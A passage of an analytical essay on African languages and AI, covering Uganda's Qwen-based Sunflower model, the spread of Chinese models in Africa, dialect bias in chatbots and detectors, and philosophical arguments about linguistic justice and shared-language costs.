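### Uganda's Sunflower

Uganda has about 40 languages, and most commercial models support few of them. In October 2025, Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, released Sunflower, a model it built by further training Qwen 3.

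Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sunflower* that much of the text they needed was not online. They scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, collected proverbs and folklore, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from the radio station Simba FM. They also used Bible translations in 28 languages, some in rather archaic language. This gave them about 750 million characters, which is tiny by industry standards. Training the larger model on this text took about eight hours on eight powerful chips.

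The team tested translation in the 31 languages for which they could find a professional translator. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how closely a translation's short sequences of letters match those in a human translation.

| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, larger version | 0.435 | 0.357 |
| Sunflower, smaller version | 0.419 | 0.366 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 |
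| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0.308 | 0.237 |

Sunflower had the best average in 24 of the 31 languages. In one example, a user asks in Acholi how to apply for a passport. Sunflower lists the steps, while ChatGPT responds as if the question were about distances. But on general knowledge in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Sunflower scored 41.7 per cent and GPT-4o scored 64.8 per cent.

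Ernest Mwebaze, who leads the project, has told journalists that he chose Qwen partly because it handled Ugandan languages better than models from Meta or Google. The paper's figures partly support this. Before the extra training, Qwen 3 beat Google's Gemma 3 on three of four translation measures, but both were nearly useless. The training raised Qwen's score on the letter-sequence measure, averaged over both directions, from 0.192 to 0.400. Most of Sunflower's skill in Ugandan languages therefore came from Ugandan books and broadcasts rather than from Alibaba's original model.

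Sunflower also had a smaller default, sometimes replying in Acholi when someone wrote in Dhopadhola, a smaller related language with little training text.

### Why African developers use Chinese models

A *New York Times* report of 5 August 2026, quoted in Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa*, counts Mwebaze among "thousands of developers across Africa" who had turned to Chinese models within a year. *Foreign Policy* reported in June that Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan consultancy Qhala, thinks nearly everyone building models for African languages has chosen a Chinese one.

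Price is the main attraction. 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Foreign Policy* article, lists prices per million output tokens.

| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Kimi (Moonshot AI, China) | about $3.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, United States) | $25 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, United States) | $30 |

The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese model to search about a million legal files. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) reports that the project cost roughly $25,000, and that Simons estimated the cost of using Claude at more than $1 million. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, but the *Times* gave the same numbers.

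These comparisons set cheap Chinese models against some of the most expensive American ones. Developers can also download Gemma for free, so the comparisons largely reflect the difference between owning a copy of a model and renting access to one. Chinese companies have become the leading suppliers of good models that people can own.

The usage figures for Chinese models are impressive, but they are global rather than African. Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) cites the *Times*' analysis of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers around the world access to about 400 models. Chinese models accounted for roughly half of its use, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. They were also 19 of the 25 most downloaded open models on Hugging Face. Nolan's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026)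 reports that American businesses are warming to them as well, so the trend is not specific to Africa.

Most spending on AI in Kenya still goes to American firms, according to 环球时报's *美媒：当非洲人遇上中国AI大模型* (2026), an abridged translation of the *Times* report. A Nairobi businessman quoted in it says Chinese models save him up to 90 per cent, but many African developers pay for American models, especially for programming. The Nigerian insurance company Curacel uses a Chinese model for sorting documents and answering routine customer questions, and Western models for complex or sensitive work, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report.

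The same report concludes that technological dependence has moved rather than ended. A bank that runs a downloaded model can keep its customers' data in the building, but it still needs powerful chips, servers and people who can maintain them. Ugandans supplied the part of Sunflower that made it useful in Uganda, but it also depends on a Chinese base model, American-designed chips, and funding from the Hewlett Foundation in California and a Canadian development agency.

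### What a Luganda speaker gets from Qwen

A farmer who asks Sunflower in Luganda about the weather sees no Chinese, and the model's hidden layers are probably closer to English than to Mandarin. Mandarin therefore hardly fits the definition of a default language here. But a base model also contains the results of its post-training, including judgements about what to say and what to avoid.

The China Media Project, a research group, asked Sunflower a set of political questions in Luganda, three times each. The model described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. When asked whether Chinese firms hurt local ones, it stressed the benefits twice and once acknowledged that competition had forced Ugandans to work harder. Its answers on Taiwan's history were balanced.

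China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "socialist values", so Qwen is a plausible source for these answers. The way Sunbird trained Sunflower makes this more likely. Akera and colleagues mixed examples of instructions into the new text so that the model would keep Qwen's earlier training, and Sunflower still identified itself as Qwen 3 in answers to China Media Project. Chinese political judgements can evidently reach users through a language that Alibaba never listed.

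The test was informal, though, and nobody has trained Gemma on the same Ugandan text and asked it the same questions. One of Sunflower's answers also suggests a cause other than its Chinese base model, Qwen. Ugandan members of parliament set their own salaries, which are a public scandal. Qwen's answers readily mention this, but Sunflower's answer attributed the salaries to how hard the members work. The cause might be the Ugandan training text, Sunbird's partnership with the government, or chance. A model based on an American one would bring American assumptions, which English-speaking testers might be slower to notice.

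### Whether "colonial" is the right word

China never governed any part of Africa, and those who see a resemblance to colonial rule usually mean economic power. Ninsiima (2026) notes in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* that China has become the continent's largest bilateral creditor, and links its AI exports to its interest in African minerals and digital infrastructure. 张 (2026) reports in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* that a data centre near Nairobi, which Huawei built with a Chinese loan, does computing for the Kenyan government. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that free models are a way to sell everything around them, and that China is repeating the strategy by which Huawei came to supply so many telephone networks.

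This worry about dependence is reasonable, but the comparison is poor for language. English spread in Kenya and Nigeria because examinations, courts and office jobs required it. Some Ugandan secondary schools now teach Mandarin, but nobody needs it to become a civil servant or enter university. African parents don't face the pressure to demand Mandarin that they faced with English, though parents in Tibet and Xinjiang do, because the state there runs the schools and decides which language leads to a career.

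African officials and researchers mostly talk about keeping their options open. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's digital ministry, wants to use both Chinese and American technology. In *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*, Njaaga reports that Kenyan researchers want governments to treat Chinese models as a foundation for their own systems. Kenyans also have some reason to be wary of relying on Washington. *Китайський ШІ стрімко завойовує Африку*, a Ukrainian summary of the *Times* report, says that Kenyan officials were alarmed when Anthropic restricted access to one of its models on the American government's instructions.

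Alibaba cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it can keep later models closed, as it has with some of its strongest. After Sunflower's answers about China were criticized, Sunbird used a Google model for another project. The switch was fairly cheap because Sunbird still had its scanned books, radio transcripts and translated sentences, and the main stage of training takes less than a day. By contrast, replacing English in Kenya's schools would require new textbooks, new examinations and retrained teachers in every subject.

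## Whose English and whose manners models treat as normal

A lawyer in Lagos who writes to a chatbot in English avoids most of the problems that someone writing in Yoruba meets. But the English that models usually produce differs from Nigerian English in spelling, vocabulary, some grammar and ideas about what is polite. A language's standard variety is the form that schools, print and software treat as correct. For most chatbots, that variety is American English, written in a cheerful, orderly and rather formal style.

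### How post-training settles on one tone

Post-training can turn a slight preference among raters, who usually compare answers in pairs, into a strong habit of the model. In the standard mathematical account of the method, the odds that an answer has some feature change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of raters who prefer the feature ÷ share who do not)^(1/β)

β is a setting that limits how far training can move the model. Meta used 0.1 for Llama 3. Suppose a model opens one answer in ten by praising the question, and 55 per cent of raters like that. The odds start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by (55 ÷ 45)^10, or about 7.4. The model then praises the question in 45 per cent of its answers. If 60 per cent of raters had liked it, the figure would be 87 per cent, and everyone else would have to put up with it. Real training usually stops short of this end point, but it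 pushes in that direction.

The same effect can occur with directness. A request to a senior colleague may need a greeting and a question about the family in one place, but seem evasive with them in another. Users everywhere get the version that most raters prefer.

Rules for raters narrow the range further. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, cites interviews with data workers in Kenya, Nigeria, India and elsewhere, who felt that strict quality rules made them remove their own English from their work. Some developers train reward models, which are programs that predict raters' choices. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that reward models were about 4 per cent less accurate on texts in African American English, and often scored those texts lower. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment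 on Global Representation*, tested models on conversations from a word-guessing game, before and after post-training. They found that post-training helped more with American speakers than with Indian or Nigerian ones.

### ChatGPT's replies to Kenyan and Nigerian English

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety and counted them in the messages and the replies. One Kenyan feature is leaving out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay".

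| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | American spelling in messages | American spelling in replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 47% | 52% |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 4% | 33% |
| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 2% | 45% |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 4% | 38% |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 1% | 23% |

(The half is an average of two people's counts.)

The drop in features is less serious than it looks, because many of the American features are ordinary grammar, such as the *-s* in "that helps", which any reply in standard English will contain. A Kenyan user may also not want a chatbot to drop articles. The spelling figures are better evidence, because schools in Kenya and Nigeria teach British spelling and nobody gains when a reply changes "favour" to "favor".

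Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies. On average, they found replies to the other eight varieties 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping and 15 per cent more condescending than replies to standard American and British English, but also 10 per cent more respectful. The recruitment platform operated mainly in rich countries, so the Kenyan and Nigerian raters were living abroad.

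Asking for the local variety did not solve the problem. When both models had to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5, but raters found its replies 18 per cent more stereotyping. A Singaporean called one imitation "slightly cringeworthy". *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) describes an experiment in which a linguist asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. According to Ugwuanyi, the result borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which Nigerian academics do not use for abstracts. This caricature was far from the English Achebe had wanted, one that could carry African experience.

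These models are now old. *NaijaFacts* (November 2026) tested six leading models and two smaller ones adapted to Nigerian languages on questions about Nigeria. The leading models did best in English, then Pidgin, and worst in Yoruba. Mistral Large 3, for example, scored 17 in English, 14 in Pidgin, 7 in Hausa and 2 in both Igbo and Yoruba. Switching from English to Pidgin therefore lowered scores much less than switching to another Nigerian language. The test measures knowledge, though, so newer models might still talk down to people.

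### What models associate with a dialect

In the 1960s psychologists played recordings of bilingual people reading the same text in two languages, and asked listeners to judge the speaker in each recording without telling them that the same person had made both. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this test for language models, using pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English ("they be feelin too real") and one in standard American English ("they feel too real").

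The models, the most recent of which was GPT-4, associated the texts in African American English with words such as "dirty" and "lazy", and matched their writers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary murder trials, they sentenced 28 per cent of African American English speakers to death, compared with 23 per cent of the others. When a question explicitly mentioned Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable answers. Post-training had reduced open racism in their answers but had not removed the underlying associations.

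Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found the same bias in three later models, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models scored 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits and rated the African American versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap generally grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants, though some other versions of Llama did not show this consistently. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas naming the race had improved the answers in the earlier study. Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about the names of dialects.

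Both studies concern Americans. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) added two Nigerian varieties, Pidgin and the standard English of educated Nigerians. They gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four versions each, and asked what the speaker would be like as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The table shows how the probability of negative and positive adjectives differed from that for standard American English. A figure of +0.181 means the adjectives became about 20 per cent more probable.

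| Variety | Negative, tenant | Positive, tenant | Negative, neighbour | Positive, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +0.032 | −0.219 | +0.215 | −0.097 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | +0.181 | +0.098 | +0.086 | +0.063 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.071 | +0.159 | −0.236 | −0.018 |

African American English did worse than standard American English on all four measures. Pidgin made both kinds of adjective more likely, and for roommates it raised "loud" and "quiet" almost equally, which looks partly like confusion. Some of its associations were more specific, with "corrupt" becoming 68 per cent more probable for tenants and "foreign" 135 per cent more probable for neighbours.

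Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models favour speakers of Nigerian Standard English as tenants but penalise them as neighbours and roommates. This seems mistaken, because it relies on an average that combines positive and negative adjectives, which fell mostly because the models used fewer negative ones. By the figures in the table, these speakers did well as neighbours too.

The effects are small, only modestly larger than that of changing "likes red" to "likes blue". A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two Nigerians checked them. But the contrast between two varieties from the same country suggests that models respond to a variety's prestige as well as to where its speakers come from.

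### Whether "delve" came from African raters

In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that the word "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. The novelist Elnathan John called the comment "dangerous and colonial", and recalled that teachers had flogged pupils for speaking their own languages. The same month Alex Hern of the *Guardian* wrote that "delve" was common in Nigerian business English, and suggested that African workers had passed it on to ChatGPT while helping to train it.

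ChatGPT overused the word "delve." Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million medical research abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. It was one of 21 words that had become more common without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT used much more than human authors did.

There is little evidence that "delve" is especially African. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English that favoured the 21 words, but most of their samples held about a million words per country. Before ChatGPT, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in the larger collection of online news that Ugwuanyi used, so a million-word sample would contain only one or two examples. In the news collection, the phrase was most common in countries such as Malaysia and India, and Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. "Delve" is therefore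 unlikely to be a Nigerian speciality, but Nigerians may still use it more than Britons and Americans, as Hern claims.

It is also unclear how many Africans rated ChatGPT's answers. In 2022 OpenAI published the method it later used for ChatGPT, along with a survey of 19 of its raters. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, and the only African nationality was Zimbabwean, at 5 per cent. OpenAI has not said who rated answers for ChatGPT itself. The Kenyans who labelled toxic text for the company were helping to build a filter, which would not have taught a chatbot to write "delve".

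Post-training itself is a more plausible cause. In Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.2 used "nuanced" 84 times as often with post-training as without it. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts. After they removed careless answers, 52.4 per cent of the choices were for the abstract with more of the words that post-training had promoted. By the formula above, a preference that small could make a model 2.6 times as likely to write such an abstract.

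But the preference may be due to chance. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allowed for this. It put the preference at 0.524, with a standard error of about 0.016. They compared this figure with zero, but people choosing at random would score 0.5. The estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

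The experiment also left out "delve" because the word had become notorious. With no British or American raters for comparison, even a solid result would not show that Africans like these words more than other people do. Hurried raters anywhere might treat an impressive word as a sign of quality. Raters' preferences probably explain part of the overuse, but nobody has yet shown that African English does.

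### When people's writing passes for a machine's

Early software meant to detect machine-written text relied mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, so these detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English exam essays, written mostly by learners in China. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written. They rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. After ChatGPT rewrote the learners' essays with richer vocabulary, the detectors labelled only 12 per cent as machine-written.

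Later detectors have done better. Jiang and colleagues, who work for an American testing company, reported in 2024 that detectors trained on essays from its graduate admissions test were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But the detectors were tested on essays similar to those they were trained on, and a blog post or job application would be less similar. Even if a detector is wrong about only one honest essay in 200, a university that uses it to check 20,000 honest essays will wrongly accuse 100 people.

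In December 2025 the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' published an essay called *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*. Clients and readers had mistaken his writing for AI output. He traced his style to Kenya's primary-school leaving exam, for which teachers drilled pupils in rich vocabulary and balanced sentences.

His problem is almost the opposite of the one Liang and colleagues found, because detectors flagged their learners for using plain words. But formal prose can be predictable too. In Abdullah and Orji's experiment, Nigerian Standard English had an average perplexity of 46, compared with 71 for standard American English. This is only a hint, since a model wrote the Nigerian sentences and the American ones were based on tweets. Current detectors could easily be tested on Kenyan exam essays from before 2022. People who rely on their own ear to spot machine prose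 do not publish their error rates and are harder to test.

### Accents and mixed languages in speech recognition

An accent is harder to change than a suspicious word in an email. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five leading American speech recognisers, which got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black Americans and 19 per cent for white Americans. African accents have received much less attention. AfriSpeech-200, a 2023 collection of English recordings from 2,463 people in 13 African countries, was meant to provide material for testing and training.

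Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that each design choice in a speech recognition system works as a language policy. These choices include which languages to support, whose recordings to collect, which spellings to count as correct and what happens when the system fails to recognize speech.

Many people in Nairobi switch between Swahili and English within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A speech recogniser combines the audio with a model of likely word sequences. If that model learned from text in one language at a time, it will assign a low probability to a mixed sentence, and the recogniser may replace an English word with a Swahili one that sounds similar.

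The word error rate, the usual measure of quality, does not reflect how much an error matters. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. Suppose a patient tells a clinic's phone system *Naomba appointment ya kesho asubuhi* ("I'd like an appointment for tomorrow morning"). Writing *la* for *ya* is one error in five words, or 20 per cent, and anyone would still understand the request. Leaving out "appointment" also scores 20 per cent, but the patient may not get the appointment. In Yoruba, where tone separates "hoe" from "vehicle", a transcript without tone marks can confuse the two and still score perfectly if the correct version has no tone marks either.

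Cunningham and colleagues want native speakers to judge whether a system has kept the meaning and developers to count how often people give up, but they present no test results of their own. The word "policy" is useful because it points to decisions that someone could make differently, though it may sound too deliberate for choices that developers often make without noticing. Speakers might not always want better recognition, because it also makes eavesdropping easier.

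### Whether people start to write and speak like models

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw grey suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

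| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts (identical = 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program guessed the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| How often a program guessed the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

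The emails are the most striking result, because they mentioned no dishes or festivals that would reveal whether the writer was Indian or American. Among those written with suggestions, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time, so the program could barely tell Indian emails from American ones. Grammar correction does not explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors about equally for Indians and Americans. Suggestions moved Indians' writing towards that of unaided Americans more than they moved Americans' writing towards that of unaided Indians, though both shifts were small.

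The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. Most Indians ignored these, and the share who wrote about Christmas was 12.5 per cent without suggestions and 13.9 per cent with them. The suggestions had more effect on the details. A writer without them described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali, while a writer with them wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

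GPT-4o wrote 53 per cent of the average Indian text and 42 per cent of the average American one. Texts will resemble each other when the same model wrote about half of each. The experiment therefore shows how the model's help changes the text people send, but not whether they would write differently afterwards without it. The rise of "delves" in medical abstracts does not show that researchers' own writing has changed either, because they may have pasted in what ChatGPT wrote.

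Unscripted speech is better evidence, because people can't paste chatbot text into a conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Words associated with chatbots became moderately more common, while ordinary synonyms showed no clear trend. "Understand", for example, went from 588 to 574 uses per million words. Some convergence therefore seems likely, at least among people who talk about technology for a living. But Juzek and Ward found that nearly all of their 21 words had been spreading before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots may have sped up an existing change.

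A few fashionable words are also weak evidence that varieties of English are merging. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) treat as an open question how models affect variation within a language, and point out that more people accept a standard variety as the best than use it. Nigerians have lived with British textbooks for over a century and still speak Nigerian English. Some people could also react to chatbots by avoiding their style. A Kenyan applicant, for example, might delete "delve", a word learned at school, from a cover letter so that no one suspects a chatbot wrote it.

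## Whether dominance is unfair when mixing enriches

Nigerian English, which chatbots tend to turn into American English, is itself a result of cultural mixing. Nigerians adopted a language that came with British rule, changed it, and wrote novels, sermons and court judgments in it. Few would want to give it up. If mixing has produced so much that people value, perhaps the dominance of English is fortunate despite its ugly origin, and nobody now has grounds for complaint.

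### The case for mixing

The best-known defence of mixed cultures is the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's essay *The Case for Contamination* (2006), adapted from the book *Cosmopolitanism*. Appiah grew up in Kumasi, the capital of the Asante kingdom in Ghana. Foreign visitors to royal festivals there sometimes wince at the mobile phones, as if modern life had spoiled something pure. But the silk in kente, the cloth Asante men wear on such occasions, always came from Asia through European traders. The prints most people consider traditional West African cloth go back to Javanese batiks that the Dutch sold, and often made, in the nineteenth century. Anyone who removes the foreign parts of a culture to find an authentic one will keep finding more foreign parts.

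In Appiah's view, moral concern should start with individuals, not with nations or peoples. He thinks people are entitled to options, and nobody may keep young villagers on a cocoa farm to preserve a way of life they want to leave. Foreign products can also influence people without replacing their own judgment. A Zulu student called Sipho told a researcher that an American soap opera had convinced him that his father should also be his friend, but he did not want to copy the Western habit of sending old people to live in homes.

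Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, defends a similar view in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka had argued that minority cultures deserve protection because people choose how to live from options that their culture makes meaningful. Waldron agrees that options get their meaning from culture but denies that they must all get it from the same one. Someone of Irish descent in San Francisco can learn Spanish, listen to Verdi and practise Buddhist meditation without any loss of identity. Waldron also warns that real communities are less benign than philosophers make them sound, since loyalty to them often includes an old hatred of neighbouring groups.

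The Swedish anthropologist Ulf Hannerz came to a cheerful view of mixing through fieldwork in Nigeria, much of it in the railway town of Kafanchan. His article *The World in Creolization* (1987) applies the linguistic term "creolization", the growth of a full new language out of contact between older ones, to whole cultures. The article opens with a list of what Nigerians had made from imported and local materials, including a lively press, highlife and Afro-beat music, dozens of authors, and about as many universities as breweries.

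One gain from mixing is new languages. Nigerian Pidgin took *sabi* ("know") from Portuguese, *wahala* ("trouble") from Hausa and *una* (the plural "you") from Igbo, so it can distinguish singular from plural "you", which standard English no longer does. Tens of millions of people speak it, and the BBC has published news in it since 2017. In Nairobi, young people created Sheng, which mostly combines Swahili grammar with words from English and other Kenyan languages. The Swahili word for a minibus is *matatu*, from *tatu*, "three", after an old fare of three coins. Sheng speakers replaced the Swahili number with the English one and call it a *mathree*. Achebe's novels, too, could hardly exist without both Igbo speech and English prose.

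### Why a good result does not settle fairness

Appiah takes the word "contamination" from Roman writers, who used it for the playwright Terence's practice of combining several Greek plays into a single Latin one. Terence was born in Carthage and came to Rome as a slave. His comedies are very good, but that does not justify slavery, and people can enjoy them and still think the Romans wronged him.

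Appiah admits that it can be easy, and wrong, to idealise cultural mixture. Hannerz (1997), in *Flows, Boundaries and Hybrids*, criticises colleagues who collect examples of poor countries influencing rich ones, such as African art in London, as if these equalled the influence in the other direction. Western forms of schooling, administration and medicine have spread much further than anything that came back. Hannerz doubts that centres and peripheries have become impossible to tell apart.

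Praise for mixing doesn't settle whether a language became dominant through force, choice or both. It also leaves open whether the burdens of that dominance fall mostly on people who grew up speaking something else, whether the people whose languages mix decide how that happens or have to accept someone else's terms, and whether they get equal respect for their first language.

The answers can differ even for one language. Pidgin's speakers worked out its grammar among themselves, so they had a large say in how the languages mixed. But Pidgin has no official status in Nigeria, and many teachers treat it as broken English. A Pidgin speaker who wants a government job still has to pay for an education in the standard variety.

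### Three ways a shared language can be unjust

Linguistic justice is the branch of political philosophy that studies how people should share the burdens, opportunities and respect attached to languages. In the field's most systematic work, *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English as a shared language but still finds injustice in it. In *Linguistic Justice and the territorial imperative* (2010), he distinguishes three kinds of linguistic injustice.

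Cooperative injustice concerns the work of creating a shared language. A Kenyan who spends years learning English lets an American talk to them without any effort by the American. Distributive injustice concerns opportunities. If employers around the world want fluent English, people who learned it from their parents start with an advantage they did not earn. The third kind of injustice is unequal dignity. Even if native speakers contributed their share and everybody had the same chances, one language would still have higher status than the others, and people who identify with those other languages might reasonably feel that they were always the ones who had to defer.

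Van Parijs is fairly relaxed about costs and opportunities. He argues that speakers of other languages can take a free ride in return by using the information that English speakers put on the web. They can also learn English cheaply if governments ban the dubbing of films, so that viewers hear the original. Both suggestions suit the Netherlands better than rural Kenya. Free English text doesn't compensate someone who can't read it, and subtitles only help people who can read. But language models can turn some of that English text into answers in Swahili, so a farmer who reads no English may get part of the compensation, although through a company that charges for it.

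### How much would native speakers owe?

In *Linguistic Justice* (2002), Van Parijs proposes that benefits should stand in the same ratio to costs for everyone who gains from a shared language. De Briey, in *Cooperative justice and opportunity costs*, sets out the case of two parties, one of which learns the other's language. If *b* is the learners' benefit, *B* the native speakers' benefit, *c* the cost of learning and *t* the transfer from the native speakers to the learners, the rule is:

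b ÷ (c − t) = B ÷ t

Solving for the transfer gives:

t = c × B ÷ (b + B)

Suppose 1,000 people speak Valley and 200 speak Ridge. Every Ridge speaker learns Valley, which costs $1,000 each in lessons and lost time, or $200,000 in total. De Briey measures the benefit by the number of new people someone can talk to. Each Ridge speaker gains 1,000 and each Valley speaker gains 200, so the total for each group is 200,000. The formula gives a transfer of $100,000.

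| | Each Ridge speaker | Each Valley speaker |
|---|---|---|
| New people to talk to | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cost without a transfer | $1,000 | $0 |
| Cost with the transfer | $500 | $100 |
| New people per dollar, with the transfer | 2 | 2 |

Valley speakers owe half the cost of learning, whatever the sizes of the two groups. Every new connection has one Ridge speaker and one Valley speaker, so the groups' total benefits are always equal. The political scientist Jonathan Pool suggested a rival rule that splits the cost equally among individuals. Everyone would then pay about $167, so a Valley speaker would pay as much for 200 new contacts as a Ridge speaker pays for 1,000. Under Pool's rule, people may also have to pay more than the shared language is worth to them.

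English is a harder case because its learners can also use it to talk to each other, as a Kenyan and a Korean might. Ethnologue counts 372 million native speakers and 1,121 million others. If no two learners had previously shared a language, native speakers would receive about a fifth of all the new connections and would owe about a fifth of the cost. Many learners did already share one, as two Swahili speakers do, so on this measure native speakers' fair share is between a fifth and a half. Most now pay nothing, which is certainly less than that. But this measure treats all connections as equally valuable, and a clerk in Nairobi may care far more about talking to one employer than to a million strangers.

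De Briey, who had helped to develop the rule, later objected that it ignores what people could have done with their money or time. For example, two professors, Yannick and Axel, share a flat that costs 1 to clean. Yannick hates dust and gets a benefit of 6 from the cleaning, while Axel gets 2. Equal ratios of benefit to cost would make Axel pay a quarter of the cost. But Axel gets a benefit of 10 for every unit he spends on playing the bagpipes, so a quarter of a unit would bring him 2.5 there, and contributing to the cleaning leaves him worse off. De Briey therefore subtracts the lost alternative from each person's benefit, which lowers Axel's share to a seventh.

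The correction makes sense for flatmates but has an unattractive result for languages. In an example with groups of 20, 10 and 1, the two smaller groups learn the language of the largest. The single speaker of the smallest language must then also help pay for the ten other learners. De Briey grants that this looks odd, but answers that being born into a tiny group is a misfortune that distributive justice should correct. But the correction also favours whoever has the most profitable alternatives. For English, those are often native speakers in rich countries, who would owe less because they are already well off.

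### Adding a charge for every use

Most of the effort of learning a language comes once, but a tokenization premium, the extra tokens that a language needs compared with English, raises the price of every message. Suppose both groups use the same chatbot, and a year of ordinary use costs $40 in Valley. If Ridge needs 1.5 times as many tokens for the same meaning, which is roughly the estimate for Zulu, the same use costs $60.

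Over ten years the surcharge adds $200 to each Ridge speaker's costs. Even with the transfer, a Ridge speaker has then paid $700 for 1,000 new contacts, or 1.4 contacts per dollar, while a Valley speaker still gets 2. If the surcharge counts as part of the cost of having Valley as the shared language, the total rises to $240,000 and Valley speakers owe half, or $120 each instead of $100.

A Valley speaker could object that Ridge speakers who have learned Valley can avoid the surcharge by writing in it. They can, but this means the surcharge works like a fine for continuing to use their own language. The surcharge is worse for people who never managed to learn Valley. They pay the extra $20 a year and get none of the new contacts, so no ratio of benefit to cost could justify charging them.

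A simpler remedy than a transfer would be for the company to charge everyone the same price for the same amount of meaning. To collect the same $52,000 a year from its 1,200 users, it would charge each of them $43.33. Valley speakers would pay 8 per cent more and Ridge speakers 28 per cent less. The increase for the majority is small because the minority is small. A better list of tokens could also reduce the difference without raising anyone's bill.

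### Who has a say, and whose language gets respect

The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two kinds of injustice that concern knowledge. In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes a speaker too little because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it and people like them had little part in forming its concepts. Fricker's main example of the second kind is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, and Wood wrote on a benefits form that she had left for personal reasons. Officials turned her claim down.

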